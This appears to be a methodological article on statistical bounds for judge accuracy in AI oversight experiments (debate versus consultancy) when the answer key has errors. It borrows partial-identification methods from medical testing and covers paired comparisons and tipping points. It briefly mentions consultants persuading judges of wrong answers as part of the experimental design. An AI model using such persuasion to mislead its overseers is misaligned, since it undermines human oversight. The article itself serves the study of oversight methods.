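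| What the judge does when the key is wrong | *q* | True accuracy if the score is 84% and ε is 7.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Always repeats the key's error | 100% | 76.5% |
| Repeats it half the time | 50% | 84% |
| Repeats it fairly often | 30% | 87% |
| Errs as often as on other questions (independence) | 10% | 90% |
| Never repeats it | 0% | 91.5% |

A score can be too low even when the judge and the answer key share some errors. When *q* is 30%, the judge is wrong on 13% of all questions but on 30% of those with a wrong key, so its errors are clearly related to the key's. It still rejects most of the wrong keys, so the score understates true accuracy by three points. According to Obradović, Valenstein reached a similar conclusion about medical tests, reporting that slightly correlated errors could bias the results in either direction.

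An analyst shouldn't assume that a judge's *q* in an oversight experiment is above 50% just because the judge and the author of the key are both AI models. Land and Bikel found wrong-key agreement rates of 78% and 38% for AI models. With a score of 84% and a key error rate of 7.5%, those rates would imply true accuracies of 79.8% and 85.8% respectively, one below the score and one above it.

Obradović also mentions the opposite assumption, a tendency to correctly disagree, under which *q* is at most 50%. Researchers rarely expect this of medical tests, but it is easier to defend for a protocol like debate, where one side has a reason to expose the mistake behind a wrong key. Under this assumption, the judge's true accuracy would be between 84% and 91.5%.

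### Accept-or-reject verdicts

In some protocols the judge accepts or rejects a single answer. Overall accuracy then combines two mistakes that can have very different consequences: accepting a wrong answer, which lets faulty work through, and rejecting a right one, which wastes good work. A judge who believes every consultant never rejects a right answer but accepts every wrong one.

The medical measures of sensitivity and specificity also apply to the judge. The judge's sensitivity is the share of right answers it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. The key also has a sensitivity, *s*₁ (the share of right answers it marks as right), and a specificity, *s*₀ (the share of wrong answers it marks as wrong). Obradović derives sharp bounds on the judge's sensitivity and specificity from *s*₁, *s*₀ and the four counts in a table of verdicts against key entries,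 building on a general result that Cross and Manski published in 2002. Obradović writes about medical tests but notes that the bounds apply whenever someone scores a yes-or-no classifier against imperfect labels.

Obradović's example fits a consultancy experiment well. Suppose a consultant defends 100 answers, the key marks 50 right and 50 wrong, and *s*₁ and *s*₀ are both 90%. If the judge accepts 45 of the answers marked right and 5 of those marked wrong, apparent sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

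The calculation starts with the share of answers that are really right, π. The key marks as right a share *s*₁ of the right answers and a share 1 − *s*₀ of the wrong ones, so

share marked right = *s*₁π + (1 − *s*₀)(1 − π),

and therefore

π = (share marked right + *s*₀ − 1) / (*s*₁ + *s*₀ − 1).

In the example, π is 0.4/0.8, or 50%. Sherwin's correction also recovers the true numbers in this way. A value below 0 or above 1 would mean the assumed error rates can't be right. Together, π and the error rates give the number of key errors of each kind. In the example, the key marks 5 of the 50 truly right answers as wrong and 5 of the 50 truly wrong answers as right.

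Of the 50 answers marked right, 45 really are right and the judge accepted 45, but the data don't show how far these two groups overlap. If the judge's five rejections all fell on right answers, it accepted 40 right ones. If they all fell on the five wrong answers, it accepted all 45. Of the 50 answers marked wrong, five are really right and the judge accepted five, so it accepted between zero and five of the right ones. The judge therefore accepted between 40 and 50 of the 50 right answers, which puts sensitivity between 80% and 100%. Specificity has the same range by the same reasoning. Obradović proves that the overlap among the answers marked right doesn't restrict the overlap among those marked wrong, so every value in the range is possible.

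But sensitivity and specificity can't vary separately. The judge accepted 50 answers. If 40 of those are right, both measures are 80%, and if all 50 are right, both are 100%. The two are always equal in this example, so a combination such as 80% sensitivity with 100% specificity is impossible. Earlier bounds by Thibodeau and by Emerson and colleagues included such combinations because they treated each measure separately.

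This matters when someone uses the judge to estimate how often a new AI system is right. Suppose the judge accepts 60% of the new system's answers. The system's true accuracy then ranges from 60%, if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 100%, to 66.7%, if both are 80%. Ignoring the link between the two measures would widen this range to between 50% and 75% (calculated here with Obradović's formulas). Both ranges assume that the judge performs equally well on the new system's answers, which may not be true if the new system's mistakes are harder to spot.

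The upper limits are lower if the judge and the key share errors. If the judge tends to repeat the key's errors about right answers, it accepts, on average, at most 2.5 of the five right answers that the key marks as wrong, so sensitivity is at most 47.5/50, or 95%. If the judge also tends to repeat the key's errors about wrong answers, it accepts at least 2.5 of the five wrong answers that the key marks as right. At most 42.5 of the 45 answers that the judge accepts and the key marks as right are then actually right, and sensitivity and specificity are both between 80% and 90%. If the judge's errors were independent of the key's, both would be 100%.

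Experimenters who want others to be able to do this calculation should publish all four counts. If they reported only that the judge accepted 50 answers and that 50 answers in the whole set were really right, the judge's sensitivity could be anything from 0 to 100%.

Even with the full table, we can't tell whether the judge is better than the key. Obradović proves that a single study can never show that a test is better than its reference on both sensitivity and specificity, although it can show that the test is worse on both or better on one.

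### The COVID-19 antigen test

Obradović used these bounds to re-examine BinaxNOW, Abbott's COVID-19 antigen test. In the main study, 460 people with recent symptoms took both the antigen test and a PCR test. PCR found 117 infections. The antigen test missed 18 of them, which gives the apparent false negative rate of 15.4%. It also came back positive for five of the 343 people with negative PCR results.

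If PCR catches 90% of infections and never gives a false positive, the 117 it found are 90% of the total, so 130 people were infected and PCR missed 13. The antigen test caught at most five of those 13, because it had only five positive results among the people who tested negative on PCR. It therefore caught between 99 and 104 of the 130 infections and missed between 26 and 31, which gives the range of 20% to 23.9%.

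The apparent rate of 15.4% lies outside this range. This can happen with a false negative rate because the reference test's errors also change the number of people who count as infected, whereas an overall accuracy score always lies between *a* − ε and *a* + ε. The 8.3% rate quoted in the test's instructions is even further from the range, but PCR errors don't explain the whole gap because that figure came from interim results on a smaller set of patients.

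Assuming shared errors does not change this result. The assumption would limit the antigen test to catching at most half of the 13 infections that PCR missed, or 6.5, but the data already limit it to five. In a separate study of 877 people without symptoms, the assumption narrows the range for the false negative rate from 28.8–38.1% to 33.1–38.1%.

The 90% figure for PCR matters more. Obradović took it from two earlier papers, one of which estimated 90.3% by retesting samples from people who tested negative and then positive soon afterward. If the analyst knows only that PCR catches between 80% and 90% of infections, they can calculate the bounds for every value in that interval and take the union of the results. Obradović proves that this union is also sharp. In the main study, it widens the range for the false negative rate to between 20% and 32.3%, as an earlier version of Obradović's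 paper shows. If PCR caught more than about 95% of infections, the apparent rate of 15.4% would be possible again, unless the analyst also assumed shared errors (computed here from the published counts).

An experiment in which judges look for flawed answers could have the same structure. If the experts who wrote the key overlooked some flaws but never marked a sound answer as flawed, the share of flaws that a judge appears to miss could be lower than any true share consistent with the data.

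### Are the bounds too wide to be useful?

The range for a single accuracy is usually 2ε wide, however many questions the judge answers. A key error rate of 7.5% gives a range of 15 points, wider than the gap of about nine points between debate and consultancy in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. A reader could reasonably doubt that such a range is useful. Emerson and colleagues, who derived bounds themselves, wrote that if very little is known about a reference test, comparing a new test with it is "a futile exercise".

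Obradović replies that a sharp range already uses all the information in the data. If it is wide, the analyst can narrow it only by using a better reference or by adding assumptions that may be false. A single corrected figure looks more precise because it includes such an assumption. Obradović also calls the range a "domain of consensus", since any further assumption about how the errors are related can only select part of it. An analyst who believes the errors are independent will put the judge's true accuracy at 90%, and one who believes they are shared will put it below 84%, but both can accept that it is between 76.5% and 91.5%.

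This is a good defense of reporting the range, though it doesn't make a wide range more informative. Sometimes the range is narrow. In a separate study of 929 people with symptoms, the bounds on BinaxNOW's false negative rate were 25.6% and 26.3%. They were close because the antigen test was positive for only two people who had tested negative by PCR, so it could have caught at most two of the infections that PCR missed. More detail about where the labels came from can also narrow the range. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer used labels from three language models to estimate what share of a collection of texts was toxic. They roughly halved the width of their bounds by tracking which model had flagged each text and using that model's accuracy, instead of only counting flags.

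An analyst can also look for evidence that rules out extreme values of *q*. The lowest accuracy in the range is possible only if the judge repeats all of the key's errors, and the highest only if the judge repeats none. If *q* is between 10% and 80%, the range for the judge who scored 84% narrows to between 79.5% and 90%. A sensible report gives the range without any assumption about *q* first, then narrower ranges with the assumptions that produce them. Econometricians already work this way. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of the field, describes a 2008 paper by Molinari that derives sharp bounds under an array of assumptions about the extent and type of misclassification.

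Whether a range is too wide also depends on the decision it informs. A developer who needs judges to be right at least 75% of the time can accept the judge who scored 84%, since the lower limit is 76.5%. If the requirement is 80%, the developer needs to know more about the key or about *q*.

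## Bounding the difference between two protocols

Oversight experimenters usually want to know which of two protocols is better, and by how much. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported that human judges scored 84% with debate and 74% with consultancy. If 4% of the answer key were wrong, true accuracy would be between 80% and 88% with debate and between 70% and 78% with consultancy. Subtracting opposite ends of these ranges gives a true difference of between 2 and 18 points. This range would contain the true difference, but it is often wider than necessary because the same errors in the key can affect both scores.

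### How wrong keys distort a comparison

On two-option questions, true accuracy under each protocol is *a* + ε(1 − 2*q*). If the key error rate is the same in both arms of the experiment, subtracting one accuracy from the other gives

*D* = (*a*₁ − *a*₂) − 2ε(*q*₁ − *q*₂).

The first bracket is the measured difference, *d*. The second is the agreement gap, δ, which is the first protocol's wrong-key agreement rate minus the second's. So

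*D* = *d* − 2εδ.

If judges match wrong keys equally often under both protocols, δ is zero. Both scores may be wrong, but by the same amount, so the measured difference is correct however many errors the key contains. The formula includes a factor of 2 because a wrong key reverses the result of a question. If only the first protocol's judge matches the wrong key, the experimenter records the first protocol as one question ahead when it is actually one behind.

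Suppose *d* is 10 points and ε is 4%. If judges match 60% of the wrong keys under the first protocol and 20% under the second, the true difference is 6.8 points. If the rates are swapped, it is 13.2 points. The true difference reaches its extremes of 2 and 18 points only if judges match every wrong key under one protocol and none under the other.

Chen and Le (2026), in *Suggested Is Not Superseded*, prove the single-protocol half of this result in terms of errors: the measured error rate equals the true error rate plus the key's error rate, minus twice the rate of shared errors. They studied systems that decide whether an AI assistant should discard a stored fact about its user. On 27 uncertain cases, Claude Sonnet 5 disagreed with a human annotator on 10. The key, a majority vote of three AI annotators, two of them Claude models, disagreed with the human on 11, including seven of the same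 cases. If the human was right, Sonnet made 10 mistakes, but scoring it against the key would count only seven. Another system that made 10 mistakes but shared none with the key would be scored as making 21. The two systems would be equally accurate but appear 52 percentage points apart (computed here from the published counts).

Something similar may have happened when Chen and Le compared a system that passed uncertain cases to Sonnet with a simpler one that used a strict threshold. On development data scored against the AI majority, the first system discarded 94.4% of the facts it should have discarded, compared with 77.8% for the second, and made fewer premature deletions. On new data, with the person's labels for the contested cases, the two systems had the same rates of correct discards and premature deletions. Chen and Le attribute the change partly to errors shared with the key and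 partly to the small development sample.

*BigO(Bench)* (2025), which tests whether language models can write code of a specified complexity, points out that a wrong label is wrong for every model, so its effect largely cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's. In its simulations, the difference between two models' scores was 1.8 to 3 times as variable when each model had its own set of wrong labels as when all models shared one set. This is a good reason not to compare a key error rate directly with a gap between scores. But the simulations corrupted labels at random, so the errors were unrelated to any model's mistakes. The cancellation is much less reliable if one model tends to make the same mistakes as the key.

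### If the errors are independent

Under independent key errors, *q* is 1 − *p* for each protocol. The agreement gap is then (1 − *p*₁) − (1 − *p*₂), which equals −*D*. Substituting this into the formula gives *D* = *d* + 2ε*D*, and therefore

*D* = *d* / (1 − 2ε).

With a key error rate of 4%, a measured difference of 10 points becomes 10.9 points after correction. As long as the key is right more often than not, the true difference has the same sign as the measured one and is larger. Independent key errors can therefore hide a real effect but, on average, can't create a false one, and many people think of all label errors this way. When the errors are not independent, δ can be positive and wrong keys can create an apparent advantage.

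### Different questions in each arm

When each protocol has its own questions, experimenters often assign them at random. Random assignment equalizes ε on average, because the key's author made any mistakes before the assignment. It does not equalize *q*, which depends on how judges behave under each protocol. Similarly, random assignment in a drug trial balances the patients' ages but not the drugs' side effects.

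Even ε will rarely be exactly equal. If 200 questions include eight with wrong keys and an experimenter splits them at random into two arms of 100, each arm gets exactly four of the eight only 28% of the time. With separate error rates, the true difference is

*D* = *d* + ε₁(1 − 2*q*₁) − ε₂(1 − 2*q*₂).

The true difference is smallest when judges match every wrong key under the first protocol and none under the second, which gives a lower limit of *d* − ε₁ − ε₂. The upper limit is *d* + ε₁ + ε₂. If the arms are the same size, splitting the wrong keys unevenly between them doesn't change these limits, because the two error rates add up to 8 points whether the eight wrong keys fall four and four or six and two. But with an uneven split, equal values of *q* are not enough to make the errors cancel. If judges match 20% of wrong keys under both protocols, and the error rates are 2% in the first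 arm and 6% in the second, a measured difference of 10 points corresponds to a true difference of 7.6 points.

Separate rates are safer when assignment wasn't random. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't develop their consultancy baseline until June, and the participants changed in between. They also reused some questions. Their result held after they adjusted for differences between judges, but that adjustment can't show whether the two arms had the same share of wrong keys.

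### The same questions under both protocols

An experimenter who runs both protocols on the same questions can learn much more about the difference between them. The following example again uses scores of 84% and 74%, but the counts are invented. There are 200 two-option questions, each judged once under each protocol.

| Whose judge matches the key? | Questions | First protocol's lead per question if the key is right | First protocol's lead per question if the key is wrong |
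|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 146 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first | 22 | +1 | −1 |
| Only the second | 2 | −1 | +1 |
| Neither | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The two judges gave the same answer on 176 of the questions. They are either both right or both wrong on each of these, so errors in the key don't affect the difference. Only errors on the 24 discordant questions can change it, so those are the obvious ones to audit. If the key is entirely right, the first protocol's judge is right on 22 of the 24 and the second's on 2, so the first protocol leads by 20 questions, or 10 percentage points.

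With a key error rate of 4%, eight keys are wrong. The first protocol's lead is smallest if all eight are among the 22 questions where only its judge matched the key. Each wrong key then reduces the lead by two questions, so it falls from 20 questions to four, or 2 points. The lead is largest if both questions where only the second protocol's judge matched the key have wrong keys. It then rises to 24 questions, or 12 points, and the other six wrong keys cannot raise it further. The true difference is therefore between 2 and 12 points, instead of between 2 and 18.

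The first protocol's true accuracy can be as high as 88%, and the second's as low as 70%, but not both at once. That 18-point lead would require the first judge to reject all eight wrong keys and the second to match all eight. There are only two questions on which the second judge matched the key and the first didn't.

In general, let *b* be the share of questions on which only the first judge matches the key, and *c* the share on which only the second does. The measured difference is *b* − *c*. Wrong keys can affect at most min(ε, *b*) of the first group and min(ε, *c*) of the second, so

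*d* − 2 min(ε, *b*) ≤ *D* ≤ *d* + 2 min(ε, *c*).

Both limits are sharp if ε is an upper bound on the key error rate. They are also sharp if ε is the exact rate, provided the remaining wrong keys fit among the questions on which the judges agree. The tipping point for the claim that the first protocol is better is the ε at which the lower limit reaches zero. However bad the key is, the true difference can't exceed *b* + *c*, the share of discordant questions, which is 12% here.

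The same principle applies to rules for deciding when to accept an image classifier's predictions, which Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*. They note that the largest possible difference between two costs can be smaller than the highest possible value of one minus the lowest possible value of the other, because these extremes may require incompatible assumptions about the same records.

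The gain from calculating the range of the difference directly can be large. In *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) compared 2,399 pairs of classifiers using the true labels only for items on which the two disagreed. They wanted to choose a classifier whose F1 score (discussed below) was certain to be within 0.01 of the better one's. They could do this for an average of 79% of pairs when they calculated the range of the difference directly, but only 7% when they subtracted separate ranges. Their labels were missing rather than wrong, but in both cases the direct method does better because an unknown label must have the same value for both classifiers.

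Human experiments often have several judgments on some questions and one on others. If every question has equal weight, the analyst can calculate each question's gap as the share of judges who match the key under the first protocol minus the share who match it under the second. The measured difference is the average of these gaps. Correcting a wrong key reverses the sign of that question's gap, so to find the lower limit, the analyst assumes that the wrong keys fall on the questions with the largest positive gaps. If three of four debate judges match the key and one of four consultancy judges does, the gap is half a question, and reversing it lowers the total lead by one question, compared with two when the gap is a full question.

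A before-and-after comparison, like the one by Carro and colleagues, is also paired, so the judge's first answer can replace the second protocol's answer in the formula. A judge who gives the same answer both times adds nothing to the true gain, whatever the key's answer is.

### Questions with more than two options

With four options, two judges can both disagree with the answer key and still give different answers. Both are wrong if the key is right, but if the key is wrong, one of them may be right. Some questions in the "neither" row could therefore change the difference between the two protocols.

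Each such question can move the lead by one. A wrong key on a question that only one judge matched can still move it by two if the other judge's answer is right, or by one if both judges are wrong. To find the upper limit in the example, the analyst first puts wrong keys on the two questions that only the second judge matched, which raises the lead to 24 questions. The analyst then puts the other six on questions where neither judge matched the key and their answers differ. If there are at least six of these among the 30, the lead rises to 24 + 6 = 30 questions, and the upper limit is 15 points. If there are only three, it is 13.5 points. The lower limit is still 2 points, because all eight wrong keys can fall on the 22 questions that only the first judge matched, where each can lower the lead by two.

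The general formula for the difference is

*D* = *d* + ε[(*g*₁ − *q*₁) − (*g*₂ − *q*₂)],

where *g* is again the share of wrong-key questions on which the judge gives the right answer. With two options, *g* is 1 − *q* and the formula reduces to *d* − 2εδ. Two protocols with the same wrong-key agreement rate can still differ in *g*, if judges who reject a wrong key are better at finding the right answer under one of them.

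The analyst needs the judges' answers to calculate these limits, because a record of who matched the key doesn't show whether two judges who missed it gave the same answer. Wei and colleagues make the same distinction when they separate images that a classifier gives the same wrong label before and after a disturbance from images that it gives two different wrong labels. The extra detail narrows the range for some of their measures.

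Michael and colleagues avoided the complication by reducing four-option reading questions to two options, the official answer and the wrong answer that careful readers most often called the best distractor. If the right answer was one of the two dropped options, both judges are wrong and the true lead on that question is zero. The two-option limits still hold because they already cover a reversal of the lead, which is a larger change than a drop from one to zero.

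### Measures other than accuracy

When the judges agree on a question, an error in its answer key cancels out of a comparison of their accuracy, but it may not cancel out of other measures. In *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, Kuboyama (2026) revealed the true labels only for items on which at least two candidate models disagreed. These labels were enough to identify the most accurate model in all 108 conditions tested, but never enough to identify the best model on AUGRC, a measure of how well a model performs when it can decline to answer.

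The F1 score has the same problem. It is twice the number of real positives that a classifier finds, divided by the number of real positives plus the number of items it calls positive. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues give an example in which two classifiers disagree on three of ten items. The first calls all three positive and the second calls all three negative. Only one of the three is really positive, so the second classifier gets one more of the ten items right. But the F1 scores also depend on the seven items on which they agree. With the same number of real positives, the scores could be 0.20 for the first classifier and zero for the second, or 0.80 and 0.86.

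This matters for oversight because *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports its results in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers. It uses macro-F1 because a judge who gives the same verdict every time can score well on accuracy. In the ten-item example, the second classifier's lead in macro-F1 is 3 points in one case and 9 in the other (computed here). A comparison in macro-F1 therefore needs its own bounds, which must allow for key errors on every question, including those where the judges agree.

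### Why agreement with wrong keys might differ

When the key is wrong, the debater assigned the key's answer defends a false answer, but this does not by itself break independence. If nobody in the session knows which answer the key favors, the debate runs as it would with a correct key, and only the scoring is reversed. A judge who picks the true answer in 84% of debates would match the wrong key in the other 16%.

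The same is true of consultancy. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants arguing for the answer marked wrong deceived judges 40% of the time. Judges scored 74% overall, so if there were equal numbers of honest and dishonest consultants, judges wrongly rejected about 12% of the honest consultants' answers. If the key were wrong, a consultant assigned the key's answer would persuade judges 40% of the time, and a consultant assigned the other answer would fail to persuade them 12% of the time. On average, judges would agree with the wrong key 26% of the time, which is their usual error rate. Debate would therefore have the lower *q*, but only because it is more accurate.

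The questions with wrong keys may be unusual, however, and one protocol may be better at correcting the mistake the key's author made. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, judges in consultancy most often erred because they failed to get important evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence. If the key's author overlooked a passage in the story, a debate judge is more likely than a consultancy judge to hear about it, reject the key and be marked wrong. That would make δ negative, so the scores would understate debate's advantage.

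Published explanations of judges' errors can't settle this, because they also rely on the key. In the same experiment, most wrong verdicts in debate were attributed to the "correct" debater, who often chose poor quotations. But a debater defending an answer that the key wrongly marks as correct would also have trouble finding good quotations.

Michael and colleagues provide a little direct evidence. They tagged the causes of wrong verdicts and attributed 13% of those in debate and 4% of those in consultancy to a bad question, meaning one with a false premise or a plainly wrong key. Each protocol had about 25 wrong verdicts, so these percentages represent roughly three debates and one consultancy, which are far too few to rely on. If bad questions were equally common under both protocols, debate judges rejected faulty keys slightly more often, and the true difference would be about 2 points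 larger than the measured one (computed here).

The instructions in that experiment could have had the opposite effect. Michael and colleagues asked judges to pick the answer that the question writer had marked as correct, and explained to everyone how the questions had been written. A judge who suspected a mistake in the key therefore had a reason to repeat it. Hearing both sides may make it easier to guess which answer the writer intended, which would raise *q* in debate and exaggerate debate's advantage.

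AI debaters' beliefs also matter. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, measured four models' opinions on 145 subjective questions before the models argued in front of an AI judge. In both debate and consultancy, the models won more often when they defended a position they already held. If this carries over to factual questions, a model defending a wrong key will be more persuasive, and *q* will be higher, when it shares the key's misconception than when it knows the truth. The effect on δ depends on which protocol gives the model's belief more influence.

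That influence may be greatest in open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to defend. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that judges scored well when the consultant chose the right answer and badly when it chose the wrong one, which suggests that judges mostly follow the consultant. Suppose a consultant chooses the key's answer on 70% of the wrong-key questions, and the judge accepts the consultant's choice 90% of the time. The judge then matches 66% of the wrong keys. If debate judges match only 30%, a key error rate of 4% makes the experiment understate debate's advantage by 2.9 points. A consultant that rarely shares the key's mistakes would make the experiment overstate that advantage.

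In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, a proposer defends its own answer, and in debate a critic can challenge it. For programming tasks, the key marks the proposer's code as right if it passes a set of tests, even if the tests miss a bug. A critic who finds such a bug may persuade the judge to reject the code. That judge is then marked wrong, while a consultancy judge who accepts the code is marked right. In the three model pairings where debate helped, it reduced judges' endorsement of wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 points. If it reduced endorsement of code with bugs that the tests missed by as much, and such code made up 4% of answers, the scores would understate debate's lead in accuracy by less than a point.

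It is hard to estimate *q* from judges' performance on disputed questions. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports that a model's answer differed from the key on 39.9% of the 37 items where a second labeler disagreed with the key, and on 12.2% of the rest. If the key is wrong on all 37, the model matched about 60% of the wrong keys, far more than independence would predict. But if the items have two options and the key is wrong on a little over a third of the 37, independent errors would produce the same figures (computed here).

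An analyst can still narrow the range with an assumption about δ. If debate judges are no more likely than consultancy judges to match a wrong key, δ is zero or negative and the true difference is at least as large as the measured one. But this arguably assumes much of what the experiment is meant to test, namely that debate is better at exposing mistakes. A less contentious assumption is that both values of *q* are on the same side of 50%, whichever protocol's is higher. The gap between them is then at most 50 points, which halves the largest possible distortion. With different questions in each arm, a key error rate of 4% in both, and a measured difference of 10 points, the range for the true difference shrinks from 2–18 points to 6–14. For the 200 paired questions, it shrinks from 2–12 to 6–12.

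## Finding the key error that would overturn a result

An analyst can look for the tipping point of a conclusion about the true difference instead of calculating a range for that difference. The practice comes from clinical trials in which some patients' outcomes are missing. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* gives a simulated example in which some patients never return a questionnaire about their health. The analysts suppose that the missing patients in the treatment group did worse than the standard method predicts, and increase this shortfall step by step. The treatment effect stops being statistically significant at a shortfall of about 4.7 points and disappears at 7.2. Observed differences between patients who responded and patients who didn't amounted to 4 to 6 points, so a further hidden difference of 7.2 is at the edge of what is plausible.

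Analysts can also find the tipping point with algebra. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* describes setting the formula for a bound to zero and solving for the unknown quantity. Other analysts vary two assumptions at once, as in the evoke and evoke+ trials described in *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease*. Trial analysts know which outcomes are missing, but nobody in an oversight experiment knows which keys are wrong, so the analyst has to consider the worst places the errors could be.

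### Naming the conclusion

The same data can support several conclusions, each with its own tipping point. The claim that the first protocol is better fails when the true difference, *D*, reaches zero. The claim that its lead is statistically significant usually fails sooner. A developer might care only whether the lead is large enough to justify the protocol's cost, and that claim fails when *D* drops below some minimum useful size. The analyst should choose one of these claims before calculating anything, because someone who has seen the results may be tempted to choose a claim that still holds.

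Large differences generally survive more error than small ones. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026) compares the design of AI benchmarks in 2024 and 2026. Four of the larger increases it found would still be increases if 5% of the records in each year had the wrong label. Among its 13 subject categories, only two decreases would survive an error rate of 3%. The paper therefore emphasizes the larger changes and describes the smaller ones cautiously.

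### The agreement gap that would erase a lead

For two-option questions with the same key error rate under both protocols, the previous section showed that *D* = *d* − 2εδ. Setting *D* to zero gives the agreement gap that would erase the measured difference:

δ = *d* / (2ε).

If the conclusion is that the lead is at least *m*, the smallest useful size, the gap is (*d* − *m*)/(2ε). The table applies both formulas to a measured difference of 10 points, with *m* set to 4 points.

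| Key error rate | Agreement gap that erases the lead | Agreement gap that cuts the lead to 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 4% | Impossible | 0.75 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 6% | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 7.5% | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.15 |

An agreement gap can't exceed 1, so below a key error rate of 5% no pattern of errors can erase a 10-point lead. At an error rate of 20%, a gap of 0.25 is enough to erase it. Running both protocols on the same questions narrows the range for *D* but doesn't change the 5% threshold, because all the wrong keys could still fall on questions where only the first protocol's judge matched the key.

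Small leads are much easier to erase. At the 16% label error rate considered in *BigO(Bench)*, an agreement gap of only 0.09 would erase a 3-point lead on two-option questions, so such a lead is safe only if the errors almost completely cancel out.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) calculates tipping points for a different kind of AI experiment. Six language models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists, and Crayton compared how often they made unsupported claims after different follow-up prompts. For each comparison, an AI rater labeled 600 responses, 300 per prompt. The three differences were 2.3, 7.0 and 16.7 percentage points, and erasing them would take 7, 21 and 50 wrong labels, respectively. If the measured rate for each prompt could be off by five points, only the largest difference would be sure to keep its sign.

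Each response in that experiment had its own label, so one wrong label changed the difference by one response. When two judges answer the same two-option question, one wrong label can change the difference by two. If the judges shared 300 questions, about half as many errors would therefore erase the same differences.

### Judging whether the gap is plausible

An agreement gap is easier to assess as a number of questions. Suppose judges score 84% and 74% on the same 200 questions, and 15 of the keys (7.5%) are wrong. The gap of 0.67 that would erase the lead then amounts to ten questions. For instance, the first protocol's judge might match 12 of the wrong keys and the second protocol's judge only two. Both would have a true accuracy of 79.5%, but the first would be right on 156 of the 185 correctly keyed questions and three of the 15 miskeyed ones, while the second would be right on 146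 and 13.

| | First protocol | Second protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers where the key is right | 156 of 185 (84%) | 146 of 185 (79%) |
| Right answers where the key is wrong | 3 of 15 (20%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |

The second protocol would have to work unusually well on the questions where the key is wrong, while the first failed on most of them. This is hard to believe without a specific reason, such as that the AI system advising judges in the first protocol also wrote the key or was trained on it. The two wrong-key agreement rates that Land and Bikel found for AI models, 78% and 38%, differ by 40 percentage points. A gap that large between protocols would erase a 10-point lead only if at least 12.5% of the key were wrong.

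Evidence that judges share the key's mistakes doesn't by itself show a gap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine AI judges were marked wrong on 51 items in one dataset. If judges share a mistake with the key under both protocols, *q* rises in both and δ stays the same. An experimenter who uses the same AI model as judge in both arms might therefore expect a smaller gap than one who uses different models.

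*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) ranked 34 image classifiers on ImageNet pictures whose wrong labels reviewers had been able to correct. The ranking changed drastically when the corrected labels replaced the original ones, so some classifiers must have matched the wrong labels much more often than others. But removing the label errors from the full test set did not change the ranking by one common measure, because the mislabeled pictures were only a small part of the set.

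Crayton found a gap that did change a result. One difference between prompts was 9.3 points when an automatic scorer labeled the responses, but 2.3 points when the AI rater labeled the same responses. The scorer had looked reliable in a separate check, with an overall F1 score of 0.916, but its false-alarm rate there ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. These rates are imprecise because the check had only 48 responses per prompt. A scorer's overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence about whether its errors cancel in a comparison.

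### Why independent errors don't reverse the sign

The previous section showed that independent key errors can't, on average, create a false lead if fewer than half the keys are wrong. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) shows that this also holds when a scorer errs at different rates on good and bad answers. In Schultzberg's setting, an AI scorer compares two versions of a product. If the scorer is equally accurate on both versions, the expected measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). This factor is positive for any scorer that does better than chance, so the measured difference has the same sign as the true one.

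A slight difference in the scorer's accuracy between the two versions can reverse the result. In Schultzberg's example, the scorer correctly labels 90% of the old version's good answers and 95% of its bad ones. The new version gives good answers 65% of the time, an improvement of two percentage points. If the scorer correctly labels only 87% of the new version's good answers, but still 95% of its bad ones, the measured change is a decline of a quarter of a point. The tipping point is a drop in sensitivity of about 2.6 points (computed here). Scoring more answers would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

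Researchers often test their results by changing labels at random, which mostly checks for the harmless kind of error. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of language models in different countries, ran 1,000 simulations in which it flipped labels at random, at rates based on how often reviewers had disagreed with them. The models' rankings barely changed, but the paper notes that this doesn't rule out systematic bias. In the 200-question example, flipping 15 randomly chosen keys would shrink the first protocol's lead from 10 points to 8.5 on average. If the 15 wrong keys were all on questions where only the first protocol's judge matched the key, the second protocol would be ahead by 5 points.

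### Losing statistical significance

In the previous section's 200-question table, 22 of the 24 discordant questions favor the first protocol and two favor the second. An exact McNemar test gives the probability of a split this lopsided if each discordant question were equally likely to favor either protocol. Each adverse key error moves one question from the first protocol's side to the second's.

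| Adverse key errors | Split of discordant questions | True lead | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 to 2 | 10 points | 0.00004 |
| 4 (2%) | 18 to 6 | 6 points | 0.023 |
| 5 (2.5%) | 17 to 7 | 5 points | 0.064 |
| 10 (5%) | 12 to 12 | 0 points | 1 |

Five errors would make the result non-significant at the usual 5% level, but ten would be needed to erase the lead. An analyst who reports that errors in 2.5% of the key could "overturn the finding" should explain that the first protocol would still be ahead by 5 points.

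The number of questions also affects the two tipping points differently. With 2,000 questions in the same proportions, it would take 85 adverse errors, or 4.25% of the key, to make the result non-significant. Erasing the lead would still take an error rate of 5%.

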